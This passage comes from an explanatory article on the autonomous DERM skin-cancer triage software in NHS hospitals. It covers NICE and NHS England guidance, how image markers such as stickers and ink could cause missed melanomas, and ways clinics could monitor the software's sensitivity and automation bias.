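This caution also cancels much of the time saved, so hospitals want to do without the second reader. At the October 2026 meeting of European dermatologists, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results for 8,391 patients on an autonomous pathway at two hospitals. The software, almost certainly DERM, led to the discharge of 31% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up", but a missed melanoma may take years to come to light. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% under conventional face-to-face care, which is a real benefit.

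Use of DERM is growing quickly. Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using it from the autumn. At this scale, even a rare shortcut could affect many patients.

### What NICE and NHS England ask for

DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European Union's highest class for medical devices. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, an independent body reviews the company's safety reports. NICE's 2025 guidance allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE also asks for regular monitoring of DERM's performance and for a professional to review the results of everyone with black or brown skin. It reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and did not change the recommendations.

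That review is required because data on people with black or brown skin are limited. DERM missed no cancers in this group in the company's recent data, but skin cancer is rare among them, so the number of cases was small. The same reasoning would apply to photographs with an uncommon marker.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists what the company should record, including age, sex, ethnicity, skin type, lesion type, accuracy and disagreements between DERM and ordinary practice. It does not list ink, rulers, stickers or the camera. The plan recommends including sites where different staff take the photographs, such as medical photographers and healthcare assistants. Comparing those sites might reveal an effect of photographic habits.

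In March 2026, NICE downgraded the need for a study comparing DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists judging photographs. NICE had classed this evidence as "essential" and now says it "further supports" its decision. Data on workload and on darker skin remain essential. The change is understandable, since NICE already considers the indirect evidence on accuracy good, but it weakens the incentive to run the study most likely to expose unexpected misses.

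NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that patients give informed consent. It also suggests that a hospital consider a second reader at first and move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence" in how it runs the system. But a hospital could become confident too early. If it sees 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, and DERM misses 3% of the cancers, it will have about two misses to learn from. The British Association of Dermatologists took a more cautious position in 2025, telling The Independent that all patients should have some input from a dermatologist until there was more evidence.

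### Whether a shortcut has harmed anyone

The main studies of stickers, ink, drains and scanners do not report any patient harmed by a shortcut. They were unlikely to find one, because they tested software on stored images or on lesions that doctors were already managing. NICE's guidance on DERM does not attribute any missed cancer to a marker either.

This absence of reported cases is weak evidence of safety because such a case would be hard to recognise. A patient with a wrongly cleared melanoma may return a year later to a different clinic, where the doctor may not know that software ever assessed the lesion. Anyone who found the original photograph would see only that the software had missed a melanoma, as every classifier sometimes does. To show that a sticker caused the miss, an investigator would need to run the same version of the software on the photograph with the sticker removed.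 Even if the result changed, that would not show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the patient's outcome.

Examining many misses together would work better. At 97% sensitivity, DERM would have missed about 57 of the 1,889 melanomas in the company's data. If a marker appeared in 10% of all melanoma photographs but in 40% of the missed ones, it would be in about 23 of those 57 instead of the 6 expected by chance. One hospital would have too few misses to reveal this pattern, but national reviewers could detect it by using cancer registry records to identify patients whose cancer was found after a benign result.

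### Taking images and monitoring the software

The safest rule is to photograph the skin before anyone draws on it or places a ruler or sticker, and to give the software that photograph. Staff who need a ruler or sticker can then take another photograph for the patient's record. Cropping is a reasonable fallback when the only photograph has ink at its edge, as the Heidelberg ink study showed. If a scale bar is built into the equipment, the clinic should test the software with that exact bar, since the effect depends on the bar's design.

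Removing every marker can also cause problems if the software has learned to rely on them. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins, who helped develop G-AUDIT, describes this risk in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. Clinics should therefore test software on the type of photograph they will use. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a new product, DERM Zero, would assess ordinary smartphone photographs without a dermoscopic lens or a clinician's review. Results from photographs taken with the lens cannot show how well DERM Zero will work.

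Radiology departments cannot withhold chest drains or position every patient the same way, but they can record whether each patient had a drain, which machine took the film and whether the patient was standing. They can then calculate the software's sensitivity separately for each group. For pneumothorax, sensitivity in patients without a drain matters most.

Kelly and colleagues recommend that each healthcare provider build its own test set from a representative sample of its patients and keep it away from developers. Such a test set would reveal many local problems, but it would contain few cancers with any particular marker. In the clinic example, only 15 of the 1,000 lesions are cancers with a sticker. A hospital could add paired photographs of known cancers, with and without the marker.

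Clinics can also check the software without biopsies or follow-up by comparing the share of lesions it calls benign when a sticker is present and when it is not. If staff use stickers regardless of the diagnosis, the two shares should be about the same. In the clinic example, they are 99% and 52%, a gap that would be obvious within a few dozen patients. When staff choose which lesions to mark, a gap may only reflect their choices, but it would still be a good reason to investigate.

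If the clinic finds a gap, a dermatologist should examine a random sample of patients in the suspect group whom the software cleared. A sample of 75 from the 297 cleared lesions with a sticker would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 12 missed cancers. A sample of 75 from all 658 cleared lesions would include only about two of the 16 missed cancers on average, too few to show that stickers were to blame.

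Hospitals that keep a second reader should also watch how often that reader disagrees with the software. NICE suggests that the company track this rate to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. If the rate falls, the software may have improved or the readers may have stopped checking. To tell which, a hospital could occasionally add known cancers with a false "benign" result to the cases for review, as long as those cases could not affect a real patient's care.
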